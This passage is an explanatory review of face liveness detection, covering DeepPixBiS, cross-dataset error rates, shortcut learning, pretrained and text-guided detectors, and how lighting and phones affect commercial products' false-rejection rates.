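George and Marcel compared DeepPixBiS with a detector based on LBP. On the Replay-Mobile dataset, the half total error rate was 0% for DeepPixBiS and 12.1% for LBP. They also used four tests from OULU-NPU, each with a different kind of change between the training and test images, and included the results Liu and colleagues had reported for their complete system. Each figure below is the average of two error rates, the BPCER and the APCER for the attack type (print or video) that was harder to detect.

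| What changed | LBP | DeepPixBiS | Depth and pulse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capture conditions | 32.3% | 0.4% | 1.6% |
| Attack devices | 25.1% | 6.0% | 2.7% |
| Cameras | 25.9% | 11.1% | 2.9% |
| All of these | 48.3% | 25.0% | 9.5% |

Both neural networks did much better than LBP. DeepPixBiS had the lowest error in the first test, while the system that used depth and pulse did better in the other three. This does not show which target is better for a single selfie, because the depth and pulse system used video. DeepPixBiS scores each frame separately, but George and Marcel averaged its scores over 20 frames from each video. Averaging can cancel out an occasional bad frame, so DeepPixBiS may have a higher error on single images.

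Averaging the cells can miss an attack that covers only part of the face. If 150 of the 196 cells have a value of 0.9 and the other 46 have a value of 0.2, the average is 0.74, so the image passes a threshold of 0.5 even though nearly a quarter of it looks suspicious. In training, an all-zero grid also labels any uncovered skin as an attack. *Partial Attack Supervision and Regional Weighted Inference for Masked Face Presentation Attack* (2021) argues that such labels may be unsuitable for partial attacks. George and Marcel suggest marking only the affected cells as 0, which would require someone to outline the attack in each training image.

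Researchers have since tried other training targets and larger networks. *Revisiting Pixel-Wise Supervision for Face Anti-Spoofing* (2020) proposes training on grids of several sizes, so that the network learns both fine detail and overall appearance. Silent-Face-Anti-Spoofing uses the image's Fourier spectrum as a training target, according to the model's page on Clarifai, an AI platform. *Benchmarking Vision Foundation Models for Domain-Generalizable Face Anti-Spoofing* (Feng, Gallin-Martel and colleagues, 2026) compares large vision models already trained on general image collections.

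### From score to decision

Researchers usually choose the threshold on a separate development set, at the point where the two error rates are equal, and keep it fixed for the test. Commercial products come with a default that customers may be able to change. Verifik scores images from 0 to 1 and by default passes only those above 0.6. Customers can change this threshold, but not to below 0.5.

A score of 0.9 does not mean that the person is 90% likely to be genuine. Innovatrics, another vendor, warns customers in its *Passive Liveness Detection* documentation not to read its scores as probabilities. One reason for caution is that attacks may be much rarer among a bank's customers than in the training data. George and Marcel, for example, removed images from the larger group until they had equal numbers of genuine and attack images. Scores from different products are not interchangeable either,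 since each vendor chooses its own scale.

Some images never receive a score. When Chingovska and colleagues' software found no face in a video frame, it used the face position from an earlier frame. If no earlier position was available, it discarded the frame. A product that receives one selfie has no earlier frame, so it must reject the image or ask for another. Verifik rejects a picture before scoring if, for example, the face box is smaller than 224 × 224 pixels, the pupils are less than 80 pixels apart, the head is turned more than 30 degrees or something covers the face. It also requires at least 25 pixels between the face box and the edge of the picture, and does not allow cropped images.

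When Verifik rejects a picture as unusable, it returns the reason, so the app can tell the user to move closer or find better light. It reports a low liveness score separately, because the picture was usable but did not look live. A third result covers technical failures, which Verifik advises customers to treat as a reason to try again. If an app showed the same error message for all three, a genuine user who was too far from the camera would not know what to change.

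Rejected images can also make a detector look more accurate than it is. Suppose 100 genuine users each send one selfie, and the software rejects 10 for poor quality and flags 2 of the remaining 90 as attacks. The error rate among scored images is 2.2%, but 12 of the 100 users failed to get through. So it matters that NIST counts images the software cannot process. Strict quality rules may still be worthwhile if most users succeed on a second attempt, but an error rate for single images does not show whether they do.

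### What vendors disclose

Vendors of single-image products explain the general idea but few details. The fullest account is *Single Frame Passive Liveness* (2020) by ID R&D, the maker of IDLive Face. It describes passing the selfie through a sequence of neural networks, each of which "examines a different element of the image". The software combines their outputs into one score, then converts that score to a value between 0 and 1, using real-world data to balance the two kinds of error.

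ID R&D's *Single Frame Facial Liveness Detection* (2022) adds that the ideal check uses the same selfie as the face matcher, which avoids having to process video. The company also considers a 50-kilobyte image sufficient at its recommended settings, according to Biometric Update's *ID R&D publishes paper to explain passive facial biometric liveness detection*. Seventh Sense's *Image format*, by contrast, recommends formats that preserve every pixel and warns that stronger compression can reduce accuracy. Both vendors may be right about their own products, since a detector that relies on large shapes needs less fine detail than one that relies on print dots.

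ID R&D's published description omits the number of networks, what each one examines and how the software combines them. It also does not identify the people, phones and attack types in the training data. Mitek, which acquired ID R&D in 2021, now sells IDLive Face. Mitek says in *Imperceptible facial liveness detection* that the product needs only one selfie, but also describes passive liveness as analysing "facial features, depth, and movement". One still image contains no movement, and Mitek does not explain how both statements can be true.

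It can be unclear who made a detector. Verifik refers to an "underlying engine" without naming it. Verifik's limits on face size, pupil distance, borders and head angle are identical to those of Seventh Sense, and some of the wording is the same. The two products may share a supplier, although neither company says so. This would matter to a bank that bought both as independent checks, because two copies of one detector would tend to miss the same attacks.

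## Why accuracy on one dataset does not carry over to another

George and Marcel's DeepPixBiS detector made no errors when trained and tested on the Replay-Mobile dataset. In *LoRA-based Adaptation Alone Is Not Enough*, Lorenz, George and Marcel later trained the same detector separately on each of four other public datasets. Its average error was 3.4% on new images from the dataset it had trained on and 43.1% on the other three, where guessing would give 50%. Researchers have known about this gap for more than a decade, and much of the later work on single-image detection tries to close it.

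### The main public datasets

Most public datasets consist of short videos, each labelled as genuine or as a type of attack. The table describes five that appear often in research. Most of the details come from *Generalized Presentation Attack Detection* (Costa-Pazo, Jiménez-Cabello and colleagues, 2019).

| Dataset | Year | People | Cameras | Attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replay-Attack | 2012 | 50 | One laptop webcam | Prints; a phone and a tablet |
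| CASIA-FASD | 2012 | 50 | Two webcams, one digital camera | Warped and cut prints; a tablet |
| MSU-MFSD | 2015 | 35 | One laptop webcam, one phone | Prints; a phone and a tablet |
| OULU-NPU | 2017 | 55 | Six phones | Two kinds of print; two screens |
| SiW | 2018 | 165 | One digital camera, one webcam | Two kinds of print; four screens |

Some papers refer to CASIA-FASD as CASIA-MFSD. CelebA-Spoof, from 2020, is much larger than the others and divides its attacks into ten types. *From Intuition to Investigation* describes using images of 5,000 people from CelebA-Spoof just to train and test some small helper networks.

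A dataset can contain many images but little variety. Lorenz and colleagues took 24,000 training frames from OULU-NPU, but they used up to 20 frames per video, so the frames come from only about 1,200 videos. Frames from one video share the same face, room and camera, so each extra frame adds little. The older datasets also cover a narrow range of attacks. *Primitive-Driven Compositional Forensic Visual Prompting for Open-World Face Anti-Spoofing* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes the attacks in Replay-Attack, CASIA-FASD, MSU-MFSD and OULU-NPU as mainly conventional prints and replays.

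### Half total error rate

Most cross-dataset papers report the half total error rate (HTER), which at a threshold τ is

HTER(τ) = ½ × [APCER(τ) + BPCER(τ)]

A detector that flags every image has an APCER of 0% and a BPCER of 100%, so its HTER is 50%. A detector that accepts every image or guesses at random also has an HTER of 50%. Lorenz and colleagues call the same formula the average classification error rate (ACER). Other papers use that name for the stricter average in George and Marcel's OULU-NPU results, which includes the APCER for only the hardest attack type.

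HTER makes detectors easy to rank, but it gives the two error rates equal weight and doesn't show how much each contributed. In one of Costa-Pazo and colleagues' tests, a detector accepted 90% of attacks and flagged no genuine users, for an HTER of 45%. In another, the same method accepted no attacks and flagged 58% of genuine users, for an HTER of 29%.

Papers often also report the area under the curve (AUC), which does not depend on a threshold. It is the probability that the detector ranks a randomly chosen attack as more suspicious than a randomly chosen genuine image. A perfect detector has an AUC of 100%, and guessing gives 50%.

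### The size of the gap

DeepPixBiS dates from 2019, so Lorenz and colleagues also tested 32 newer image networks already trained on large general image collections. They adapted each network to attack detection separately on each of four datasets (MSU-MFSD, CASIA-FASD, Replay-Attack and OULU-NPU) and tested each adapted version on all four, which gave every network four results within a dataset and twelve across datasets.

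Average error ranged from 0.3% to 5.2% when training and testing used the same dataset, and from 19.8% to 42.6% when they used different datasets. The table shows four of the networks and DeepPixBiS.

| Network | Same dataset | Other datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Image encoder from LLaVA-NeXT | 0.4% | 19.8% |
| DINOv2 (giant, with registers) | 1.4% | 20.4% |
| CLIP (ViT-B/32) | 0.3% | 21.8% |
| InternViT-6B | 0.7% | 39.8% |
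| DeepPixBiS | 3.4% | 43.1% |

A good result within one dataset is a poor predictor of performance on others. CLIP and InternViT-6B differ by 0.4 percentage points when tested on the same dataset, but by 18 points on the others. InternViT-6B did not do better despite being much larger, with more than five billion parameters (adjustable numbers) compared with about 90 million in this version of CLIP.

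The error also depended heavily on the training data. The same CLIP network averaged about 10% error on the other datasets after training on Replay-Attack, but about 33% after training on MSU-MFSD. A developer with only one of these datasets could not have known which result to expect.

### GRAD-GPAD, an early measurement

Costa-Pazo and colleagues built GRAD-GPAD, a software framework that combines ten public datasets under common labels for attack type, camera, lighting and face size. They used it to test two detectors with hand-designed features. One measures texture in two colour systems using local binary patterns, and the other computes 139 measures of image quality. When the training and test data came from all ten datasets, the half total error rate (HTER) was 6.3% for the texture detector and 17.0% for the image-quality detector.

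Costa-Pazo and colleagues then trained each detector on nine datasets and tested it on the tenth. They also used those nine to set the threshold, as a developer without data from the new setting would have to.

| Test dataset | Colour texture | Image quality |
|---|---|---|
| SiW | 9.9% | 32.0% |
| CASIA-FASD | 15.5% | 41.6% |
| MSU-MFSD | 17.8% | 31.1% |
| Replay-Attack | 25.1% | 27.6% |
| OULU-NPU | 34.3% | 34.7% |

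The balance between the two errors also changed unpredictably from one dataset to another. On OULU-NPU, the colour detector flagged 3.3% of genuine presentations as attacks but accepted 72.2% of the attack type it handled worst. On Replay-Attack, it flagged 35.4% of genuine presentations and accepted 31.3% of the worst-handled attack type. It made no errors on two datasets of rigid masks, but these contain only 17 and 8 people. On a dataset that includes silicone masks, its HTER was 40.1%.

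The cause of the errors is unclear from these results because the datasets differ in so many ways. The common labels let Costa-Pazo and colleagues vary fewer things at once. They left one type of camera out of training and then tested on it. The colour detector's HTER was 12.2% for webcams, 9.1% for phones and tablets, and 7.4% for digital cameras. They did the same with face size. The detector's HTER was 8.3% on large faces after training on small and medium ones, but 25.5% on small faces after training on medium and large ones. In the test on small faces, it also flagged 47% of genuine presentations as attacks.

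In the hardest test, the detectors were trained on good cameras and easier attacks, then tested on poor cameras, difficult lighting, higher-quality copies and more realistic masks. The colour detector's half total error rate (HTER) was 41.1%, and it accepted 86% of attacks of the type it missed most often. Part of the increase in error may have come from the smaller training set, because each restriction removes videos from it.

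### Shortcut learning

The problem that Liu and colleagues warned about is known in machine learning as shortcut learning. The network relies on something that merely accompanies the attacks, such as the frame of a screen, the camera, the background, the lighting or the file compression. *Context-Predictive Low-Rank Adaptation for Face Presentation Attack Detection* (Yusuf, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) says that a cue separating real faces from attacks within one dataset may reflect how the dataset's creators recorded the data as much as the attack itself.

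Training can favour a shortcut. Suppose a research team edits most of its attack videos in a program that compresses them a second time. Traces of double compression then appear in 95% of the attack images and 5% of the genuine ones. The table compares a rule that flags double compression with one that flags print texture, both on this dataset and on a new one from an app that compresses every picture twice.

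| Rule | APCER, original | BPCER, original | HTER, original | HTER, new dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flag double compression | 5% | 5% | 5% | 50% |
| Flag print texture | 20% | 5% | 12.5% | 12.5% |

Training favours whichever rule reduces errors on the training images, which in this case is a rule based on compression. Testing on people held out from the same dataset would not reveal the problem, because their videos went through the same editing program. In the new dataset, the compression rule flags every image, including genuine ones.

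Lorenz and colleagues found indirect evidence of this problem in their three best networks. They used t-SNE, which maps images with similar features close together. After training, the images still grouped mainly by dataset rather than by whether they were genuine. The networks therefore kept a lot of information about how each dataset was recorded, which fits the poor transfer. However, a t-SNE map does not show which information a network uses to decide. A direct test would change one property of an image, such as its compression, and measure how much the score moved.

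A detector may also fail on a new dataset because it learned a real trace, such as fine print dots, that a lower-resolution camera does not record. The error rate alone does not distinguish this problem from a shortcut, but the remedies differ. Removing a shortcut requires more varied training data, while a missing trace requires a better image or other evidence.

### Leaving one dataset out, and where the threshold comes from

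Most recent papers use a leave-one-out protocol with Replay-Attack, CASIA-FASD, MSU-MFSD and OULU-NPU. Researchers train a detector on three datasets and test it on the fourth. They repeat this until each dataset has been the test set once, then average the four HTERs. This is easier than Lorenz and colleagues' test because the detector learns from three sets of cameras and rooms instead of one.

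The result also depends on the threshold. Feng and colleagues set theirs on the test set, at the point where the two error rates are equal. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) did the same in *CPG-PAD* so that their results could be compared with earlier work, and they acknowledge that this may make the results look too good.

Suppose a detector gives higher scores to images that look more like attacks. In the training datasets, genuine users score below 0.4 and attacks above 0.6, so the developer sets the threshold at 0.5. On a new phone, all the scores are higher, with genuine users between 0.55 and 0.70 and attacks between 0.80 and 0.95. The 0.5 threshold now flags every genuine user as well as every attack, so the HTER is 50%. A researcher who knows which test images are attacks can move the threshold to 0.75 and report an HTER of 0%. The AUC is 100% on both the training data and the new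 phone's data, so it does not reveal the problem either.

The operator of a deployed system cannot choose its threshold this way, because finding the point of equal error requires knowing which images are attacks, and that is what the detector is supposed to determine. A bank could set a threshold by testing the detector on genuine users it recruited and attacks it staged on a few phones. This would help with the phones and attacks it had tried, but the bank would have to repeat the work when new ones appeared.

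Zhang and colleagues also tested a threshold chosen on a separate validation set. Their average HTER rose from 2.08% to 2.28%. On CASIA-FASD it rose from 2.67% to 3.67%, while on MSU-MFSD it fell from 2.86% to 2.38%, which can happen because the equal-error threshold does not always give the lowest HTER. The small average change is encouraging, but they do not specify which dataset the validation images came from. If they came from the target dataset, the threshold would still depend on information that a developer would lack.

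Information from the target dataset can also influence which version of a network is tested. Training produces many saved versions, and developers keep the one that performs best on validation images. Yusuf and colleagues fixed the threshold before the final test, but they used labelled images from the target dataset to choose among the saved versions, though not to adjust the network's parameters directly.

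### How far the remedies have lowered the error

The table gives average HTERs from the leave-one-out protocol, including those Feng and colleagues list for two older detectors. The last column is for detectors also trained on images from CelebA-Spoof.

| Detector | Approach | Three datasets | With CelebA-Spoof |
|---|---|---|---|
| DRDG (2021) | Domain generalisation | 15.67% | – |
| GAC-FAS (2024) | Domain generalisation | 6.52% | – |
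| Feng and colleagues | DINOv2 | 7.63% | – |
| Yusuf and colleagues | CLIP, low-rank adaptation | 3.74% | 2.35% |
| Zhang and colleagues | CLIP, guided by text | 2.08% | 1.19% |
| *From Intuition to Investigation* | Language model with image tools | – | 1.30% |

The improvement since 2021 is large, but differences of about one point between the best detectors mean little. Lorenz and colleagues' test set from MSU-MFSD contains 2,398 frames, or about 120 videos. Attacks outnumber genuine presentations by at least three to one, so only about 30 videos are genuine. If a detector gives one decision per video, one mistake on a genuine video adds about 3.3 points to BPCER and 1.7 points to HTER. Face cropping, the number of frames used and the method for choosing the threshold also differ between papers.

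### Domain generalisation

Domain generalisation means training on several datasets in a way that favours features common to all of them. One approach adds a second network that tries to identify the dataset from the features. The main network learns to detect attacks while making the second network's task harder. In simplified form, it minimises

L = L(attack) − λ × L(dataset)

L(attack) is the usual loss for telling genuine images from attacks, L(dataset) is the second network's loss, and λ sets the weight of L(dataset). If the features reveal which camera or room an image came from, the second network can predict the source accurately, so L(dataset) is small and L is larger. Training therefore pushes the main network towards features that do not reveal the source.

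Some other methods hold out one of the training datasets during part of training to simulate an unfamiliar one. Others make the features of genuine faces from different datasets more alike, while letting the features of attacks vary. Cai and colleagues instead add simulated print dots, reflections and moiré to the training images to make them more varied.

These methods can only remove differences that occur in the training data. If all three datasets came from webcams, the detector would have no examples of how phone images differ. The number of training datasets also matters. When GAC-FAS was trained on only MSU-MFSD and Replay-Attack instead of three datasets, its HTER roughly doubled, from 8.2% to 16.9% on CASIA-FASD and from 8.6% to 17.9% on OULU-NPU.

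### Large pretrained vision models

George and Marcel started from layers trained on ImageNet, and many newer detectors start from networks trained on far larger collections. One such network, DINOv2, was trained on 142 million unlabeled web images to produce matching descriptions of different views of the same picture.

In April 2026, Feng and colleagues compared 15 such networks under the leave-one-out protocol. A version of DINOv2 with "registers" had the best average AUC, 96.3%. These networks divide an image into small patches, and sometimes use patches of plain background to store information about the whole image. Registers give the network somewhere else to store it, so the patches can keep their local detail, which matters for finding print dots or moiré.

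The averages only partly support Feng and colleagues' conclusion that learning without labels generally works better than learning from labelled photographs. Swin Transformer, which learned from labels, came third with 95.5%, ahead of CLIP and the newer DINOv3. The worst network, a small one that also learned from labels, scored 76.6%.

They then improved the best network by adding Cai and colleagues' simulated traces and by replacing patches of attack images with patches from genuine ones. The network had to label each patch as well as the whole image. Its HTER of 7.63% in the table is worse than GAC-FAS's, but its average AUC is slightly better (97.7% against 97.2%). Its advantage over earlier methods was clearer with less training data. When trained only on MSU-MFSD and Replay-Attack, it had an HTER of 8.3% on CASIA-FASD and 12.1% on OULU-NPU, compared with 15.1% on each for the best earlier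 results that Feng and colleagues list.

More pretraining images help up to a point. In Lorenz and colleagues' tests, the ten best networks overall were all pretrained on at least 100 million images. But SigLIP, pretrained on about 10 billion, had an error of 33% to 34% across datasets, while versions of CLIP pretrained on 400 million image-caption pairs had errors of 22% to 24%.

### Low-rank adaptation

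Training every parameter of a large network on a small dataset can erase useful things it learned earlier. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) keeps the original parameters fixed and learns a small correction. If W is one of the network's tables of numbers, or matrices, the adapted version is

W′ = W + BA

Suppose W has 768 rows and 768 columns, or 589,824 numbers. B has 768 rows and 8 columns, and A has 8 rows and 768 columns, so together they contain 12,288 numbers, about 2% as many. Their product BA has the same shape as W, but it can change W in only eight independent directions. B starts at zero, so the network initially behaves exactly as before. Lorenz and colleagues also multiply BA by a fixed factor of 2.

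When developers use LoRA on a typical version of CLIP, they adapt two matrices in each of 12 layers, which gives 24 × 12,288 = 294,912 trainable numbers, or about 0.3% of the network. This was enough for nearly perfect results within a dataset, but all 32 networks with errors of 20% to 43% across datasets also used LoRA. Lorenz and colleagues conclude that LoRA mainly sharpens the boundary between genuine and attack images within the training dataset.

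Yusuf and colleagues added another task to LoRA to teach the network how different parts of a face relate to each other. They hid 30% of the image patches, and the network had to predict the features that a slowly updated copy of itself computed from the complete image. Compared with ordinary LoRA trained for the same number of steps, the extra task reduced the average HTER from 3.97% to 3.74%. All of that gain came from MSU-MFSD, where the error fell from 4.17% to 2.50%. The error stayed the same on CASIA-FASD and rose slightly on the other two datasets. With CelebA-Spoof in the training data, the reduction was larger, from 3.45% to 2.35%.

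The test procedure may matter more than the extra task. In Yusuf and colleagues' comparison, FoundPAD, an earlier detector that also applies LoRA to CLIP, had an average HTER of 10.62%, while their ordinary LoRA version had 3.97%. With training on one dataset, Yusuf and colleagues report 11.4% for their full method, while Lorenz and colleagues report 22.3% for ordinary LoRA on the same version of CLIP. Different crops, training settings and the use of target labels to choose a network could all contribute to these gaps, but the papers do not separate their effects.

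Yusuf and colleagues also did the reverse, training on OULU-NPU, CASIA-FASD and MSU-MFSD and testing on the larger CelebA-Spoof. The HTER was 10.7%, nearly three times their leave-one-out average.

### Models guided by text

CLIP learned to give an image and its caption similar features. Developers can therefore describe the two classes in words, such as "a photo of a real face" and "a photo of a fake face", and compare an image with each description. If s₁ is its similarity to the first description and s₂ its similarity to the second, the estimated probability that it is genuine is

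p = e^(s₁/T) / (e^(s₁/T) + e^(s₂/T))

T controls how strongly a small difference affects the result. With similarities of 0.30 and 0.25 and T = 0.01, p is about 99%.

General knowledge of images and language is not enough to detect attacks without training on them. Lorenz and colleagues asked nine models that accept both images and text to rate each picture as genuine or an attack. The models' average error was between 35% and 50%.

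Short descriptions also leave out much of the evidence, such as slight errors in how skin reflects light, which are harder to describe than the edge of a sheet of paper. Zhang and colleagues therefore let the model learn 15 additional prompts made of lists of numbers instead of words. They also analysed CLIP's features to find recurring visual patterns, such as paper edges and holes, and trained the prompts to respond where those patterns occur. Their starting version of CLIP had an average HTER of 5.43%. Adding the learned prompts reduced it to 3.49%, and training them on the visual patterns reduced it to 2.08%.

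A detector with an average error of 2% can still have a much higher error rate at a strict setting. When Zhang and colleagues limited APCER to 1%, their detector flagged 5.0% of genuine presentations on average, and 8.0% on CASIA-FASD. At the average rate, about one honest user in 20 would have to try again.

The error was also higher on datasets with a wider range of people, attacks and sensors. Zhang and colleagues tested a detector on each of three such datasets (CASIA-SURF, CASIA-CeFA and WMCA) after training it on the other two. The average HTER was 9.9%. With false positives limited to 1%, the true positive rate was 71% on CASIA-SURF, 67% on WMCA and 12% on CASIA-CeFA. Adding CelebA-Spoof to the training data reduced the average HTER to 6.6% and raised the true positive rate on CASIA-CeFA to 74%.

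### Multimodal models that reason with tools

The tool-using model from *From Intuition to Investigation* gives a quick first answer, and can then enlarge part of the image, measure repeating patterns, compute local binary patterns or find edges. Its developers started with InternVL3, a general model with about eight billion parameters, and trained it in three stages. They first trained it to classify faces and explain its answers, then to use the tools, with about 16,000 worked examples written by another language model. In the last stage, they trained it on labelled images and rewarded correct answers and the use of a variety of tools.

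The developers trained this model only on CelebA-Spoof and tested it on 11 other datasets. Its HTER averaged 7.5%, ranging from 0% on CASIA-FASD to 18.0% on HiFiMask, a dataset of realistic masks. I-FAS, an earlier multimodal model that does not use tools, averaged 11.3%. I-FAS did better on three of the 11 datasets, including SiW, where its HTER was 4.0% and the new model's was 8.4%.

The tools seem to help. The model's quick answers had an average HTER of 10.5%, three percentage points higher than its final answers. A version that could only enlarge the image had an HTER of 10.6%. But the extra steps take more computing time, which may matter to a bank that checks many selfies.

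Errors in this test were also much higher than in the leave-one-out protocol. On OULU-NPU, the model had an HTER of 1.9% when its training data included the other three datasets in that protocol, but 14.5% when it was trained on CelebA-Spoof alone. FLIP, a text-guided detector, had 2.3% with CelebA-Spoof and the three datasets, and 20.6% with CelebA-Spoof alone. The training procedures were not identical, but the size of the difference suggests that the four older datasets have a lot in common, so training on three of them prepares a detector well for the fourth.

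### What cross-dataset tests leave out

Researchers have used the same four datasets for years and may have adapted their design choices to them. Zhang and colleagues, for example, compare several weights for one part of their training loss on the same test datasets they use for their main result. The weight they adopt gives an average HTER of 2.08%, and the others give between 2.80% and 5.12%. Picking the best setting on the test data makes the reported error lower than a developer should expect on new data.

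The four datasets also share their main attack types, prints and screens. Switching from one dataset to another changes the camera, room and people, but the detector is still tested on the main attack types it was trained on. Jiang and colleagues propose a harder test, which trains a detector on one of the four datasets and tests it on others that include masks, make-up, wigs and partial coverings. The usual tests also can't isolate the effect of lighting or of a particular phone, because these conditions all change together.

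Finally, researchers choose frames from finished videos, while many products receive one selfie. Feng and colleagues take five frames from each video, and Zhang and colleagues average the scores of two frames. Yusuf and colleagues use only the middle frame. This is closer to a single selfie, but the midpoint of a laboratory recording still differs from the moment when an app takes a picture.

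## How lighting, phones and automatic capture change the result

Cross-dataset tests change the camera, the room and the people together. In their scenario test of nine commercial passive detectors, Howard and colleagues instead photographed one group of volunteers with the same three phones under three sets of conditions.

### Three ways to take the same selfie

The phones were an Apple iPhone 14, a Google Pixel 7 and a Samsung Galaxy S22. All 634 volunteers took part in the auto-capture condition, and about half of them also took part in the other two. Each volunteer contributed one picture per phone in each condition.

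| | Office light | Low light | Auto-capture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guidance | Staff member | Staff member | On-screen instructions only |
| Quality check | Staff reviewed the picture | Staff reviewed the picture | App checked the face's position and size |
| Brightness | 600–650 lux | 0–20 lux | 600–650 lux |
| Colour of light | 6,100–6,250 K | Not stated | 3,200–3,350 K |

Lux measures how much light falls on a surface. The low-light range runs from darkness to a very dim room. Colour temperature, in kelvin (K), is lower for warmer, more orange light.

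For each product, Howard and colleagues compared the highest BPCER among the three phones with a limit of 3%. The limit comes from earlier tests by the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS), which funded the study. It gave the vendors some margin, since they had aimed for 1%.

### Results by product and phone

In office light, seven of the nine products kept BPCER below 3% on every phone. Four did so with auto-capture, and only one in low light. Across all products and phones, the average BPCER was 4% in office light, 8% with auto-capture and 14% in low light. The medians were lower, at 0%, 2% and 4%, because a few products with very high error rates pulled up the averages.

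Three products show how much the effect varied:

| Product | Phone | Office light | Auto-capture | Low light |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | iPhone | 0% | 0% | 66% |
| C | Pixel | 0% | 0% | 38% |
| C | Samsung | 0% | 0% | 4% |
| F | iPhone | 3% | 39% | 48% |
| F | Pixel | 2% | 33% | 26% |
| F | Samsung | 5% | 16% | 50% |
| G | iPhone | 0% | 0% | 1% |
| G | Pixel | 0% | 0% | 1% |
| G | Samsung | 0% | 0% | 2% |

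In the dark, product C flagged two out of three genuine iPhone users, but a bank that tested it only in a bright room would have found nothing wrong. Product F had trouble with both low light and auto-capture. Product G's BPCER stayed at or below 2% throughout, so a low BPCER is possible in the dark.

Some of the other products did not follow the average pattern. On their worst phones, products A, D and H did worse with auto-capture than in low light. Product D, for instance, flagged 21% of Samsung users with auto-capture and 7% in low light. Product B flagged 44% of Samsung users in office light and 16% in low light.

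In low light, each of the three phones had the highest BPCER for three of the nine products, so a bank can't solve the problem by excluding one model of phone. It has to test the combinations its customers will use. Face matchers seem less sensitive to these changes. In an earlier DHS test, the more effective matchers performed consistently across phones and degrees of control over the selfie, according to Biometric Update's *DHS selfie biometrics evaluation for remote IDV shows range in performance*.

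### A model of the odds

To estimate the typical effect of each condition, Howard and colleagues fitted a logistic model. It works with the odds of an error, p/(1 − p), where p is the probability that the product flags a genuine user. In the model, the natural logarithm of the odds is a sum:

ln(p/(1 − p)) = −4.27 + u + v + c

Here u is an adjustment for the product, v is an adjustment for the phone used with that product, and c depends on the condition. It is 0 for office light, 0.70 for auto-capture and 1.40 for low light. For a typical product and phone, u and v are both 0, which leaves a simple calculation:

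| Condition | Sum | Odds | BPCER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office light | −4.27 | 0.0140 | 1.4% |
| Auto-capture | −3.57 | 0.0282 | 2.7% |
| Low light | −2.87 | 0.0567 | 5.4% |

In the first row, for example, the odds are e^(−4.27) = 0.0140 and the probability is 0.0140/1.0140, or 1.4%. Howard and colleagues report 2.8% for auto-capture, a small difference that probably comes from rounding the coefficients. Auto-capture therefore brings a typical product close to the 3% limit, and low light pushes it well above that limit.

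Adding to the logarithm of the odds multiplies the odds themselves. Low light multiplies the odds of an error by e^1.40, or about 4.1, and auto-capture multiplies them by e^0.70, or about 2. When errors are rare, the error rate grows by almost the same factor as the odds, but at higher rates it grows by less. For example, if a product flags 20% of genuine users in office light, the odds of an error are 0.25. Low light would raise the odds to about 1 and the error rate to 50%, two and a half times as high.

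The model also gives the spread between products and between phones. The product adjustment u has a variance of 2.46, so its standard deviation is 1.57, slightly larger than the effect of low light. In office light, a product one standard deviation better than typical would have a BPCER of 0.3%, and one that much worse would have 6.3%. For phones, the variance is 1.13 and the standard deviation is 1.06, and the same calculation gives BPCERs of 0.5% and 3.9%. Howard and colleagues conclude that error rates vary almost as much between phones as between vendors, but on the model's own scale, the standard deviation for phones is about two-thirds of that for products.

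The model adds the same 1.40 for low light to every product on every phone, although product C went from 0% to 66% on the iPhone and product B improved on the Samsung. The fourfold increase is an average over nine very different products, so a buyer cannot use it to predict how any one product will perform. The model also has no term for individual volunteers, although the same people appear repeatedly in the data, so its p-values (below 0.001 for both conditions) need some caution.

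### Limits of the comparison

The low-light result is easier to interpret than the auto-capture result, because staff guided the volunteers and reviewed the pictures as they did in office light. With auto-capture, several things changed at once: the volunteers had no help, the light was warmer and came more directly from the front, and the apps cropped the face differently on Apple and Android phones. Any of these could have raised the error, so the 0.70 in the model measures their combined effect. Testing the apps under the office lamps as well would have shown how much of that effect came from the lighting.

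Small differences around the 3% limit could also be due to chance. About 300 people took part in the controlled conditions, so a product with a true BPCER of 3% would flag about nine of them on each phone, but the count could easily range from 4 to 15. Chance cannot explain rates such as 66%, but a product near the limit might pass one test and fail the next.

The study included no attacks, so it measured only how often the products flagged genuine users. A detector that accepted every picture would have scored perfectly. The two kinds of error can differ widely. In a DHS test reported in 2026, eight of 12 passive products met the limit for flagging genuine users (BPCER), but only one met the limit for accepting attacks (APCER), according to Biometric Update's *RIVR results show biometric liveness detection effectiveness highly variable*. Howard and colleagues also warn that a high BPCER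 in poor conditions may push operators to loosen the detection threshold.

The study covered only three phones, while customers may own any of thousands of models. It also tested no light levels between 20 and 600 lux, a range in which many people take selfies at home in the evening.

### How darkness hides fine detail

Howard and colleagues did not investigate why low light caused errors, but random variation in the light reaching the camera's sensor may be one reason. Light arrives as particles called photons, and if a point on the sensor collects N of them on average, the count typically varies by about √N. With 10,000 photons, the variation is 100, or 1% of the signal. Dimming the light from 625 lux to 20 lux, a factor of about 31, leaves 320 photons and a variation of 18, or 5.6%. Noise of that size can hide the faint texture of skin or print.

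In dim light, a phone can keep the shutter open longer, but then a small hand movement blurs the picture. It can also smooth away the noise, but this removes some real texture. Either way, a genuine selfie loses fine detail and starts to resemble a copy.

More light does not always help. Cognitec's product documentation page *Presentation Attack Detection* warns that strong ambient light can affect detection in the system it describes, which provides its own light for the face.

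Researchers were slow to measure these effects. Costa-Pazo and colleagues wrote in 2019 that lighting strongly influences the colour and texture features most detectors use, but that nobody had properly studied its effect on performance on new data.

### Processing inside the phone

Two phones can produce different fine detail even in the same light, because each one processes what its sensor records. The phone fills in missing colours, reduces noise, sharpens edges and compresses the file. Many phones also combine several exposures into one picture.

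The clearest measurements come from image forensics, where investigators use a faint, fixed pattern in every picture to try to identify the camera that took it. This pattern, known as photo-response non-uniformity (PRNU), arises because some points on a sensor respond slightly more strongly to light than others. *Empirical Evaluation of PRNU Fingerprint Variation for Mismatched Imaging Pipelines*, a 2020 paper, compares patterns extracted from the same images after different processing. The correlation between them dropped by 62% on average, even though the researchers had chosen default settings and trained a neural network to imitate a standard camera's output closely.

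Processing can add patterns as well as weaken them. Apple's portrait mode, which blurs the background, also adds artificial noise. *Apple's Synthetic Defocus Noise Pattern* (2025) describes how this noise can lead investigators to attribute a photograph to the wrong camera. This noise might also mislead a liveness detector that looks for regular fine patterns, although the paper includes no test of this.

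Phone software does not necessarily remove all fine detail. *A New Hope for PRNU on Modern Smartphones?* (2026) presents evidence that patterns specific to one device survive modern processing. The risk for a liveness detector is that the remaining detail, even if plentiful, differs from the detail in its training images.

### Compression

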